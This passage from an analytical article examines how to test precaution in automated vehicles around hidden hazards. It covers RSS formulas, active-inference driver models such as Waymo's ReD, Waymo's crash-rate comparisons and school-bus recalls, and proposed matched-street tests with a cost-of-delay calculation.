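The rear car is travelling at v₂ and the front car at v₁. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at rate b. A negative result counts as zero. The formula is the same as the one for the fuzzy model's safe distance, except for the rear car's acceleration and a fixed margin. When a car gets too close both lengthways and sideways, RSS requires it to brake at a rate of at least b, whereas the fuzzy model responds gradually.

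The safe distance depends heavily on the chosen values. With the speeds from the cut-in example, a response time of 0.75 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 7 m/s², it is about 79 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 49 metres if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s². RSS can prove that a car avoids certain collisions, but only if everyone behaves within the assumed limits.

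Hidden road users are harder to include because their position and speed are unknown. The paper accepts that the familiar excuse "but I couldn't see him" is often true. It defines the **exposure time** as the first moment when nothing blocks the line between the car and the other road user. The car can't respond to that person any earlier, so it has to protect them by how it approaches the obstruction.

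A simple calculation shows how demanding full protection would be. Suppose a car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian could step out from between any two of them. The pedestrian has to cover a distance g to reach the car's path, at a speed of up to u. To be sure of not hitting them, the car must have stopped by the time they get there, which gives a maximum speed of

v = b × (g/u − ρ)

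With a gap of 1.5 metres, a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car that allows for pedestrians walking at 1.5 m/s can travel at about 9 mph. If it allows for 2 m/s, it must keep below 5 mph. If it allows for a child running at 3 m/s, it can't pass the parked vehicles at any speed.

The RSS paper recognises this problem and warns that caution without further assumptions would produce "over defensive, non natural driving". It therefore adds "reasonable assumptions" that a driver may make about how other road users behave. These assumptions can allow a practical speed, but only at the risk that the car hits somebody who doesn't behave as assumed.

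*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) criticises how RSS handles this choice. RSS gives two criteria that a car must meet to avoid responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. Its developers don't disclose the assumptions behind the criteria or how they assessed the remaining risk. The critique also notes that the main purpose of RSS is to exclude responsibility, not to show that the risk is reasonable. A car could satisfy the rules and still hit a running child if the child moved faster than the rules required the car to expect.

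Every rule for hidden road users needs assumptions, so the criticism is about who chooses them and whether others can examine them. RSS at least states how fast a hidden child might run and how much braking a car may count on, so a regulator could decide what those values should be.

### Choosing a speed without a visible threat

Models of ordinary driving also set speeds before an emergency, though their developers usually want to explain human behaviour rather than define a safety standard. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) represents a driver's sense of danger as a field over the road ahead. At each point, the model multiplies the driver's belief that something will happen there by how bad it would be. It then controls the car to keep the total below a threshold.

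This one rule produced behaviour consistent with published findings in seven situations, including narrow lanes, curves and objects beside the road. The model can therefore respond to a narrow street before anyone does anything surprising. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which presents a rival model, notes that this one covers only static scenes with no other road users.

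Their own model uses **active inference**, a theory from computational neuroscience that explains behaviour as an attempt to avoid surprise. In this theory, living things expect the conditions that suit them and act to bring those conditions about. For example, a fish expects to be in water, and a driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and not hit anything.

A simulated driver built on this theory considers many possible plans, each a series of steering and pedal movements over the next few seconds. It predicts what it would observe under each plan and chooses the one with the lowest **expected free energy**:

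expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

A plan's pragmatic value measures how well its predicted observations match the driver's preferences. A likely crash lowers it a lot, and driving below the preferred speed lowers it slightly. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn from the plan. It is high when what the driver would observe depends on something still unknown, such as whether anybody is standing behind a van.

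The second term, epistemic value, gives the driver a reason to act before any hazard is visible. In one of the 2024 model's two simulated tasks, the car has to pass an object that blocks the view. Epistemic value leads the driver to seek a better view, which Engström, O'Kelly and colleagues describe as "looking around the corner" in *Active inference as a general framework for modeling human driving behavior*. Once the uncertainty is resolved, the driver can proceed. In the other task, the driver divides attention between the road and something inside the car, and epistemic value makes the driver look back at the road.

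Of the models discussed here, this one comes closest to the way a careful driver takes precautions. The caution comes from the driver's uncertainty, so it can end when the view clears. The simulations show that such behaviour can emerge from the theory, but they don't establish how much a careful driver would slow down. The model also responds to sudden events much faster than people do.

### ReD, Waymo's newer reference driver

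Waymo and researchers at Delft University of Technology extended this model to emergencies in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Waymo calls the model **ReD**, for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

ReD estimates the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead from the size of its image in the driver's eye and how fast the image grows. It can't register very slow growth, so it may take a while to detect that a distant car is braking. It then predicts many movements the other vehicle could make over the next six seconds. At first, it favours movements that obey the rules, such as staying in lane. If the vehicle breaks a rule, the model treats further violations as more likely.

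At each step, the model compares the expected results of its current plan with what the driver would prefer. It counts any shortfall as surprise. As in the trial version of Waymo's timing model, surprise builds up until it reaches a threshold. ReD then makes a new plan, which may involve braking, steering or both, and can revise it several times as the situation changes.

In one simulated emergency, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front one brakes. ReD's simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. The total response time of 1.4 seconds results from these three steps in the model.

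ReD doesn't require people to annotate each conflict, so engineers could run it on thousands of scenarios. Unlike NIEON, it also has to select a manoeuvre without information about how events will turn out.

The researchers compared ReD with human data in three kinds of emergency. In the first, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. Across 896 simulations, ReD responded more slowly when it had more time, as people do. It also braked harder in more urgent situations.

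In the second, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the driver's lane at one of three angles. The human data came from the simulator study by Johnson and colleagues, with 21 or 22 drivers at each angle. At the steep and shallow angles, ReD usually escaped on the same side as the human drivers. At the medium angle, where most people crashed, ReD crashed in 82% of runs.

The third test used a junction where a vehicle turned right into the driver's lane without giving way. The researchers hadn't used this scenario to set the model's parameters, so this test is the best evidence that ReD can handle new situations. ReD's typical response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers'. Both avoided most collisions when the other vehicle started from a standstill but often crashed when it arrived without stopping.

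These results support ReD as a model of how attentive people react. They give less support to Waymo's description of it as a "careful and competent human driver", because the researchers compared it with ordinary participants and counted matching their crash rate as a success. Making the model more humanlike sometimes made it less cautious. When the researchers removed its expectation that others would follow the rules, it avoided nearly every collision at the junction. They kept the expectation because without it the model reacts to harmless traffic in ways that people don't.

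### Waymo's claim about proactive avoidance

When Waymo introduced ReD in June 2026, it said the model goes beyond last-second reactions and "can model proactive avoidance", showing how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. That ability would fill the gap that Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged in NIEON, but the published tests did not examine it.

Each of the three comparisons with human drivers involved one visible vehicle whose actions created the danger, so none included a latent hazard. A driver might have anticipated some of these actions, for example by easing off in case a car waiting at the junction pulled out. Participants in the junction study each faced three of these conflicts, and their responses changed with repetition, which suggested that they had begun to expect trouble. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*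 uses only each person's first response, which is sensible for measuring surprise but leaves out most of the human data in which anticipation might appear.

ReD didn't choose its approach speed in these tests either. The researchers set its preferred speed equal to its starting speed, so before the emergency it had a reason to keep that speed. Schumann, Engström and colleagues explain in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, an earlier version of the paper, that they also adjusted how hard ReD expected the vehicle ahead to brake, within a limit, so that the starting gap would count as stable following.

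In the braking tests, ReD hit the vehicle ahead only when it started half a second behind. The researchers attribute those collisions to ReD reacting too slowly, but a careful driver would have been further back. Even at 60 km/h, the motorway regulation requires a gap three times as long.

Switching off the term that makes an active-inference driver look round corners made no significant difference in the three tests, except to response times behind a braking vehicle. The researchers expected this, because the driver could do little to learn what the other vehicle would do next. The term did change the model's behaviour in a supplementary simulation with limited visibility, which shows that ReD retains some of the earlier model's ability to seek information. However, that simulation was not one of the comparisons with human data.

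Schumann and colleagues also ran a simulation with no emergency, in which an oncoming car stayed in its lane. In 19 of 20 runs, ReD carried on as before, while a version without the expectation that other drivers follow the rules often braked or moved aside. This is useful evidence that ReD isn't over-cautious, but it doesn't show whether ReD would slow down when it had good reason to.

Waymo's statement therefore plausibly describes what the theory allows, but the published evidence doesn't validate ReD as a standard for precaution. The researchers say the model needs further work to represent several road users hidden behind obstructions. They also say its way of judging movement doesn't properly cover a pedestrian stepping into the street ahead, which is what happened in Santa Monica.

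ReD can also miss rare hazards because it represents its beliefs as 75 equally likely versions of the situation. If a child is behind a given parked car one time in 10,000, usually none of the 75 versions will include a child, and the model won't slow down for one. Developers could give rare but serious possibilities extra weight, but the amount they chose would largely determine how cautious the model was.

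With the published settings, ReD would start the 24th Street scenario at the Waymo car's speed of 17 mph, and its preferred speed would also be 17 mph. To test precaution, someone would have to set the preferred speed independently of the Waymo car's speed, give the model a belief about children hidden by the queue, and have it drive the approach. They would also need to compare its speed with that of careful drivers on similar streets.

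### When each model starts to act

The table lists the models by what prompts them to act. A "yes" in the last column means the model can respond to a latent hazard involving a hidden road user, whether or not anyone has shown that its response is right.

| Model | Starts to act when | First action | Responds to hidden road users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIEON | A response time has passed since the first observable evidence of a conflict | Brakes hard, with or without swerving | No |
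| Regulation 157 cut-in formula | A car is 30 cm into the lane, plus 0.35 s | Brakes at 6 m/s² | No |
| Careful-driver model | A car has strayed more than 0.375 m from its lane centre, plus 1.15 s, and a collision is less than 2 s away | Brakes at up to 7.6 m/s² | No |
| Fuzzy safety model | A visible car is drifting towards its path and the gap is below the safe distance | Brakes gently, in proportion to the danger | No |
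| RSS | The gap is below the safe distance, or an assumed hidden road user requires a lower speed | Brakes at a set minimum rate, or limits its approach speed | Yes, within its assumptions |
| Kolekar and colleagues' risk model | Perceived risk would exceed a threshold | Adjusts speed or steering | No |
| Active-inference model of 2024 | It is uncertain what an obstruction hides | Seeks a better view | Yes, in simulation |
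| ReD | Accumulated surprise reaches a threshold | Makes a new plan to brake, steer or both | Not tested against human drivers |

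## What crash rates add to reaction tests

Nobody has yet shown how any of these models compares with a careful driver when the hazard is hidden. Crash rates avoid this problem because calculating them doesn't require a model of a driver. Analysts count a fleet's crashes on public roads, divide by the miles it has driven, and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same area.

Crash rates are the strongest reply to Koopman's complaint because they include crashes whatever their cause. If a car passes a row of parked vehicles too fast and hits someone, the fleet's crash rate goes up even if the car braked perfectly. The rate doesn't go up if the car slows early and no conflict arises. Unlike a reaction score, a crash rate therefore reflects how often conflicts arise. If Waymo's cars regularly neglected precautions that matter, they should be hitting more people than they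 do.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the best-known journal study, covers 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

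Waymo has since applied the same methods to almost five times the distance. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

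| Crashes, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

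The single-vehicle row is the most relevant to precaution. No other road user surprises the driver in these crashes, so people avoid them mostly by watching the road and choosing a suitable speed. But drunk and sleepy drivers have many of these crashes, and a computer could do far better than them without being especially careful.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the operators' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, based on Waymo's mileage data. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval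 60% to 75%).

In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Keeping a safe distance helps prevent these crashes, so the result is some evidence of precaution as well as quick braking. Needless braking might get a car hit from behind more often, but Waymo's rate for that was 40% below the human rate. The confidence interval for this second comparison just includes no difference.

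*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, so it can include operators that publish no mileage. In crashes between vehicles on straight, crossing paths, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. These figures don't show whether the automated vehicle had stopped early out of caution, braked hard at the last moment or hesitated in the junction.

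### Pedestrians

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. Waymo reports this as a 93% reduction and shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts. A standard calculation for small counts, which treats the benchmark as exact, gives a confidence interval of about 84% to 97%. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the expected number would be 63, and the reduction would still be 89%.

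Empty cars affect some of Waymo's other injury figures. In nearly half of the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' comparison, the Waymo had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. But an empty car endangers a pedestrian as much as an occupied one does, so occupancy doesn't explain the pedestrian result.

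The institute's data include only one pedestrian crash, too few to confirm the result. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's pedestrian crash rate is 76% below the human rate, with a confidence interval from 97% below to 69% above. For cyclists, their estimate is 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes and with an even wider interval. The firm evidence on pedestrians therefore comes from Waymo's own analysis, though anyone can download and check the crash reports it uses.

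### Better than the average driver

Waymo announced its latest figures on 24 September, calling the data "unequivocal" and saying that at least 841 people had avoided injury. This is the difference between Waymo's injury crashes and those expected of average drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison legitimate, but they warn that a crash rate below that of humans doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

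Waymo defends the choice on its safety data page. It wants to measure how its cars change current safety, and nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so analysts can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Waymo also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, which added a stricter benchmark based on recent models. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The comparison with recent models accounts for better brakes and safety features, but not for more careful drivers.

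Waymo's pedestrian injury crash rate is so far below the average driver's that a stricter benchmark might not reverse the result. Waymo's cars had seven such crashes where average drivers would have had 93, so a careful driver would have to injure pedestrians about one-thirteenth as often as average to match them. Careful drivers may well be several times safer than average, but Koopman's supporters have no data showing a difference that big. This evidence makes it hard to argue that Waymo's cars are generally reckless around pedestrians.

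A low crash rate still doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from precaution. The institute's overall ratio of 0.32 could come from 20% fewer conflicts and a 60% lower chance of crashing in each (0.8 × 0.4), or from 60% more conflicts and an 80% lower chance of crashing in each (1.6 × 0.2). In the second case, the fleet would be taking more risks than human drivers and relying on braking to avoid crashes.

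### Rare crashes and small places

Crash rates are weak evidence about the worst outcomes because these are so rare. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but an average driver would have had only about one over that distance. At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six, and Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

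A good overall crash rate can also hide a bad result in one setting. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes occurred on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. That difference could reflect where the cars drive, and nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to calculate a rate.

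Suppose the streets around schools at drop-off time, a much smaller category than a city, account for 1% of expected pedestrian injury crashes, or about one of the 93. If Waymo's cars were three times as dangerous there as the average driver, they would have about three crashes there. Adding three to the present seven would still leave an overall reduction of 89%. By Waymo's definitions, the Santa Monica collision should be one of the seven, but the total doesn't show whether the car approached too fast.

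### The school buses

Some failures of precaution never enter the crash count because nobody gets hit. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, whether or not they can see a child. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to take this precaution in the autumn of 2025.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin district about a car that drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road".

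Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its software includes features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update widely deployed in September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and start the car moving again while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

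The report also says that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" as the cars passed the buses. That defence may be true, and a car that passed a bus illegally could still have done very well in a reaction test if a child had run out. But the law requires drivers to stop so that a child's safety doesn't depend on how fast they can brake.

Waymo's crash record did not reveal its illegal passes of school buses either. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that, when announcing the recall, the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The illegal passes had no effect on that figure. If one such pass in a thousand injured a child, a fleet that made a hundred of them would still have a 90% chance of causing no injuries. Video, school districts' records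 and Waymo's own monitoring exposed the violations. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 over a single incident, reasoning that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably had others.

Waymo considered the November update sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

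Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The Waymo behaved no worse than the drivers around it, and for a while it behaved better, which shows that matching typical drivers can be a low standard.

NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether Waymo's software fix for the school bus incidents was adequate and what caused the later ones. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

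Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The period since March includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The fault was on the road for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards, so the weekly rate could have fallen a lot even though most of the incidents came after the fix. Those later incidents do show that the fix didn't end the violations, and the January case suggests that some had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired.

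### Failures that escape both measures

Waymo's reaction tests and crash record are more convincing together than separately. The crash record makes it unlikely that the cars react well in simulation but keep driving into situations they can't escape. The reaction tests cover dangerous conflicts that the fleet may have met only a few times, or never. Both give good reason to expect the cars to cause fewer injuries than average drivers would over the same miles.

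Crash rates and reaction tests can't be combined to measure precaution, because they compare Waymo with different human baselines. The reaction tests use NIEON, which is always attentive, while the crash rates use the average driver. If we subtracted the benefit of better reactions from the total reduction in crashes, the remainder would include the difference between those two baselines as well as any benefit of anticipation.

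Both measures can therefore miss a failure of precaution if it causes too few crashes to affect the total. Passing a stopped school bus is one example, and Waymo's other recalls in 2026 provide more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In another recall notice, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

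A closed freeway lane may be empty for a mile and then have a road crew in it. A reaction test would start when the crew came into view, after the car had made the mistake of entering the lane. Waymo's published crash comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake either, even if the car hit someone, because they cover only surface streets.

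## How to test precaution and the cost of caution

To catch mistakes such as entering a closed but empty freeway lane, a tester has to start watching before any hazard is visible and score runs in which nothing happens. Existing simulators and test tracks allow both. It is harder to choose a fair moment for a hidden hazard to appear, and to penalise a car for being more cautious than the risk justifies.

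### Moving the handover back

In Waymo's comparisons, NIEON takes over after the automated car has chosen its speed. A test of precaution would move the handover point back to the first cue. For the Santa Monica crash, that means the stop sign in front of the school, before the left turn. The reference driver would make the turn, see the queue of vehicles, and choose its own speed and lane position. The automated system would do the same in a separate run.

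This no longer compares reactions alone, as Scanlon and colleagues wanted, but the tester can still separate the effects of approach and reaction by running every combination of the two drivers' approaches and reactions. The rough calculation for Santa Monica did this for several approach speeds, whereas Waymo published results only for 17 mph.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) reverses Waymo's arrangement by holding the car's reaction constant. A simulated car passes a parked truck that hides people crossing the road. When the car can see a pedestrian, an emergency controller takes over and brakes very lightly at a constant rate. Because this reaction is so weak, the car's safety depends mostly on how it approaches the truck.

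An early handover requires a reference driver that can choose a sensible approach speed, and nobody has yet validated one against careful human drivers. Until someone does, because good drivers choose different speeds, a tester could ask several driving examiners to drive the same street and use the range of their speeds.

### When should the child run out?

Drivers who choose their own speeds arrive at different times. Suppose two cars start 30 metres from the point where a child will cross, one at 17 mph and the other at 13 mph. The faster car gets there in 3.9 seconds and the slower one in 5.2. A child running at 3 m/s crosses a car's path in about 0.7 seconds, so a child timed to meet the faster car has left the path before the slower one arrives. The slower driver avoids a collision by luck, as the faster driver would if the child were timed to meet the slower car.

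The tester therefore has to decide what to hold fixed. The table compares the options for a driver who responds in 0.8 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². The child comes into view 1.5 metres from the car's 2-metre-wide path.

| What the tester fixes | Approach at 17 mph | Approach at 13 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The child's starting time, set to meet the faster car | Conflict | No conflict |
| The car's distance when the child appears | Needs 9.7 m to stop | Needs 6.8 m to stop |
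| The time to collision when the child appears | Needs 1.28 s to stop | Needs 1.16 s to stop |
| Nothing: the child starts at many different times | Front of car hits child for starting times within a 0.60 s window | Same, within a 0.57 s window, with 45% less crash energy in total |

Fixing the car's distance from the child when the child appears, as the Santa Monica calculation in an earlier section did, gives the slower driver the most credit. Fixing the time to collision instead removes much of that credit, because the slower car is then closer to the child.

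Trying many starting times for the child is more realistic than using one fixed trigger distance, since when a hidden child steps out doesn't usually depend on where the car is. On these assumptions, slowing from 17 to 13 mph barely changes how often the front of the car hits a child, but nearly halves the total crash energy. A score that counted only collisions would miss most of this benefit. Trying many starting times takes many runs, so it suits simulation. On a test track, a sensor that releases a dummy when the car reaches a set distance is more practical, but the tester should repeat the run with several distances.

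*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough treatment of the timing problem so far. It inserts hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic. To fix where and when a collision would happen, it uses a reference car that follows the recorded route and ignores the inserted road user. It then varies how long before that moment the hazard becomes visible.

With one second of warning, a driving program called PDM-Closed hit the hidden cyclist in 59.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% when it had three seconds. Another program, LatentDriver, did worse with more warning. In 29 cyclist situations, it avoided a collision when given one second of warning but collided when given three. In these cases it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it had probably got past before the cyclist arrived. Someone who tested only one warning time could have mistaken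 this for skill.

Ma and colleagues also guard against slow cars avoiding a collision by luck. When the hidden road user follows a fixed timetable, a run can't count as a success if the tested car is more than 0.2 seconds behind the reference car when the hazard appears. A car that slows down as a precaution may also be that late, and then its run can't count as a success either. For pedestrians and others who start from a standstill, the tested car's position and speed trigger the movement, which is fairer to a careful driver.

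The researchers also search 1,316 possible manoeuvres for one that avoids a collision. They label a case "Reactive" if they find a safe manoeuvre after the hazard appears, and "Anticipatory" if they find one only by letting the car respond earlier, as if it could see through the obstruction. When they repeat the analysis with a reference car that drives 20% slower, about half of the Anticipatory cases with pedestrians and cyclists become Reactive. The approach speed therefore partly determines whether a collision looks unavoidable after the hazard appears, as Koopman argued.

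### Matched streets

A good test independently varies whether the street gives a driver reason to expect a hidden hazard and whether the hazard appears. If a child ran out in every trial, the system would learn to expect one, and the test could not measure unnecessary caution.

| Street | Child runs out | Nobody appears |
|---|---|---|
| School drop-off, with tall vehicles queued at the kerb | Tests precaution and reaction together | Tests precaution, and whether the car speeds up once the view clears |
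| Same street on a quiet Sunday, with one parked car | Tests mainly reaction | Tests ordinary progress |

The speed limit, road width and weather should stay the same across all four versions. Further pairs can change one cue at a time, such as the time of day, the height of the parked vehicles or the presence of other children, to show which cues the system uses. In most runs nobody should appear, as on a real street.

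The main result comes from comparing the car's approach in the two rows, before anyone could have appeared. A system that takes precautions drives more slowly, or further from the parked vehicles, on the school street than on the Sunday street. Comparing the two columns checks the test itself. The car's approach should be the same in both, because nothing distinguishes the two versions until the child comes into view. If the approach differs, something has revealed the child's presence early.

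Testers can also find suitable scenes in recordings of ordinary traffic. *DRIFT* (2026) selects stretches where a heavy vehicle ahead could block the view, whether or not anything came out from behind it. Selecting scenes by this cue includes drivers who slowed early, who are missing from samples of crashes and near-crashes.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs to train and test driving models, including two that combine camera images with language. The simulated scenes are reconstructed from real streets. In both versions of a scene, a parked vehicle blocks the view, and in one of them a pedestrian walks out from behind it. These pairs correspond to the top row of the table. They test whether a model drives on when nobody appears, but not whether it would also have slowed on a street with no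 obstruction.

### What to measure before anything happens

The most direct measure of precaution is approach speed, compared with how far the driver can see. A car can stop within its view if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ s

where v is its speed, t the response time, a the braking rate, and s the distance to the nearest point where a hidden person could enter its path. With a response time of 0.8 seconds, braking at 8 m/s² and a view of 8 metres, the highest speed that satisfies this condition is just under 15 mph. The tester can calculate the margin, s minus the stopping distance, at every point on the approach.

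The margin is more useful as a measurement than as a pass-fail threshold. Requiring a positive margin at every gap in a row of parked cars would bring traffic almost to a halt, as the calculation for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety showed. Testers can still check whether the margin improves where a child is more likely to appear.

Moving one metre further from the parked vehicles also gives a driver another third of a second before a child running at 3 m/s reaches the car's path. At 17 mph the car covers 2.5 metres in that time. But moving over may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic or a cyclist, so the tester has to measure the gap on both sides of the car.

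European regulators are examining similar measures for monitoring automated cars in service. A European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the American SHRP2 recordings. It scored how well each measure distinguished crashes from normal driving, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. Both shrink just before a crash, so the result doesn't establish that either detects poor precaution much earlier. Both also need a visible road user, so neither can score a drive past an empty gap.

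Fixed limits for such measures can mislead. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which changing the threshold for "harsh" braking changed both the number of events recorded and the ranking of drivers. Typical following distances also vary with speed, visibility and road type. Comparing a car with itself on two matched streets avoids much of this problem because the road and traffic stay the same.

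### When slowing pays

Speed and distance show how much precaution a driver takes, but not whether it is enough or too much. For that, the tester has to compare the expected harm with the cost of delay:

total cost = Σ pᵢ·Hᵢ(v) + c·T(v)

For each hidden hazard i, pᵢ is the probability of a collision and Hᵢ(v) is the average harm if one happens at approach speed v. T(v) is the extra time the drive takes, and c is the cost of each extra second. The best speed minimizes the expected harm plus the cost of the extra time, Σᵢ pᵢHᵢ(v) + cT(v).

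Suppose a driver can pass a 50-metre row of parked vehicles at either 20 mph or 13 mph. The slower pass takes three seconds longer. If it delays two people, one in the car and one in the car behind, and their time is worth $18 an hour each, the delay costs 3 cents. Suppose also that the average collision with a pedestrian causes $500,000 of harm at the higher approach speed and $200,000 at the lower one. These amounts are roughly proportional to crash energy when the pedestrian's starting time varies, as in the last row of the timing table. In that case, the probability of a collision is almost the same at both speeds, so slowing down saves $300,000 per collision. Slowing down is worth the delay if the probability of a collision during the pass is higher than one in 10 million.

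Waymo's crash data give a rough idea of the actual probability. Average drivers would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over the 271 million miles Waymo drove, or about one for every 94 million stretches of 50 metres.

| Street | Probability of a collision in 50 m | Harm avoided by slowing | Cost of delay | Does slowing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average street | 1 in 94 million | 0.3 cents | 3 cents | No |
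| Street with 100 times the average risk | 1 in 940,000 | 32 cents | 3 cents | Yes |

The money values are invented, and nobody has measured whether the risk outside a school at drop-off time is 100 times the average. But both results would hold even if the value of the harm were wrong by a factor of five, because each is about ten times away from the break-even point. On these figures, a car would waste people's time if it slowed to 13 mph on every street and endanger children if it never slowed.

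The formula becomes harder to defend when many people are waiting. With 22 people delayed instead of two, the delay on the riskier street would cost 33 cents, which is more than the value of the harm that slowing is expected to prevent. Few parents would accept that a queue of drivers makes it reasonable to pass a school faster. The people who save time aren't the ones who might get hurt, and the British legal standard of a careful driver doesn't allow this kind of trade-off between them. A regulator could instead set a maximum risk to pedestrians and use the cost of delay only to choose between speeds within that limit.

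### What too much caution does on the road

**Over-caution** is precaution that does more harm, through delay, obstruction or new risk, than it prevents. In the example, the only harm is delay, but an automated car that slows or stops when others don't expect it can also block the road or cause a collision.

Obstructed traffic is the easiest drawback of caution to observe. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars getting stuck behind stopped delivery trucks where a human would cross the double line. Waymo taught its cars to cross it too, as part of an effort to make them "confidently assertive". The article also includes a second-hand story of a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. A company that hears complaints about slow cars every day but very rarely hears about a child hit by a fast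 one has an incentive to reduce caution. Without a separate measure of precaution, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has reduced caution too much.

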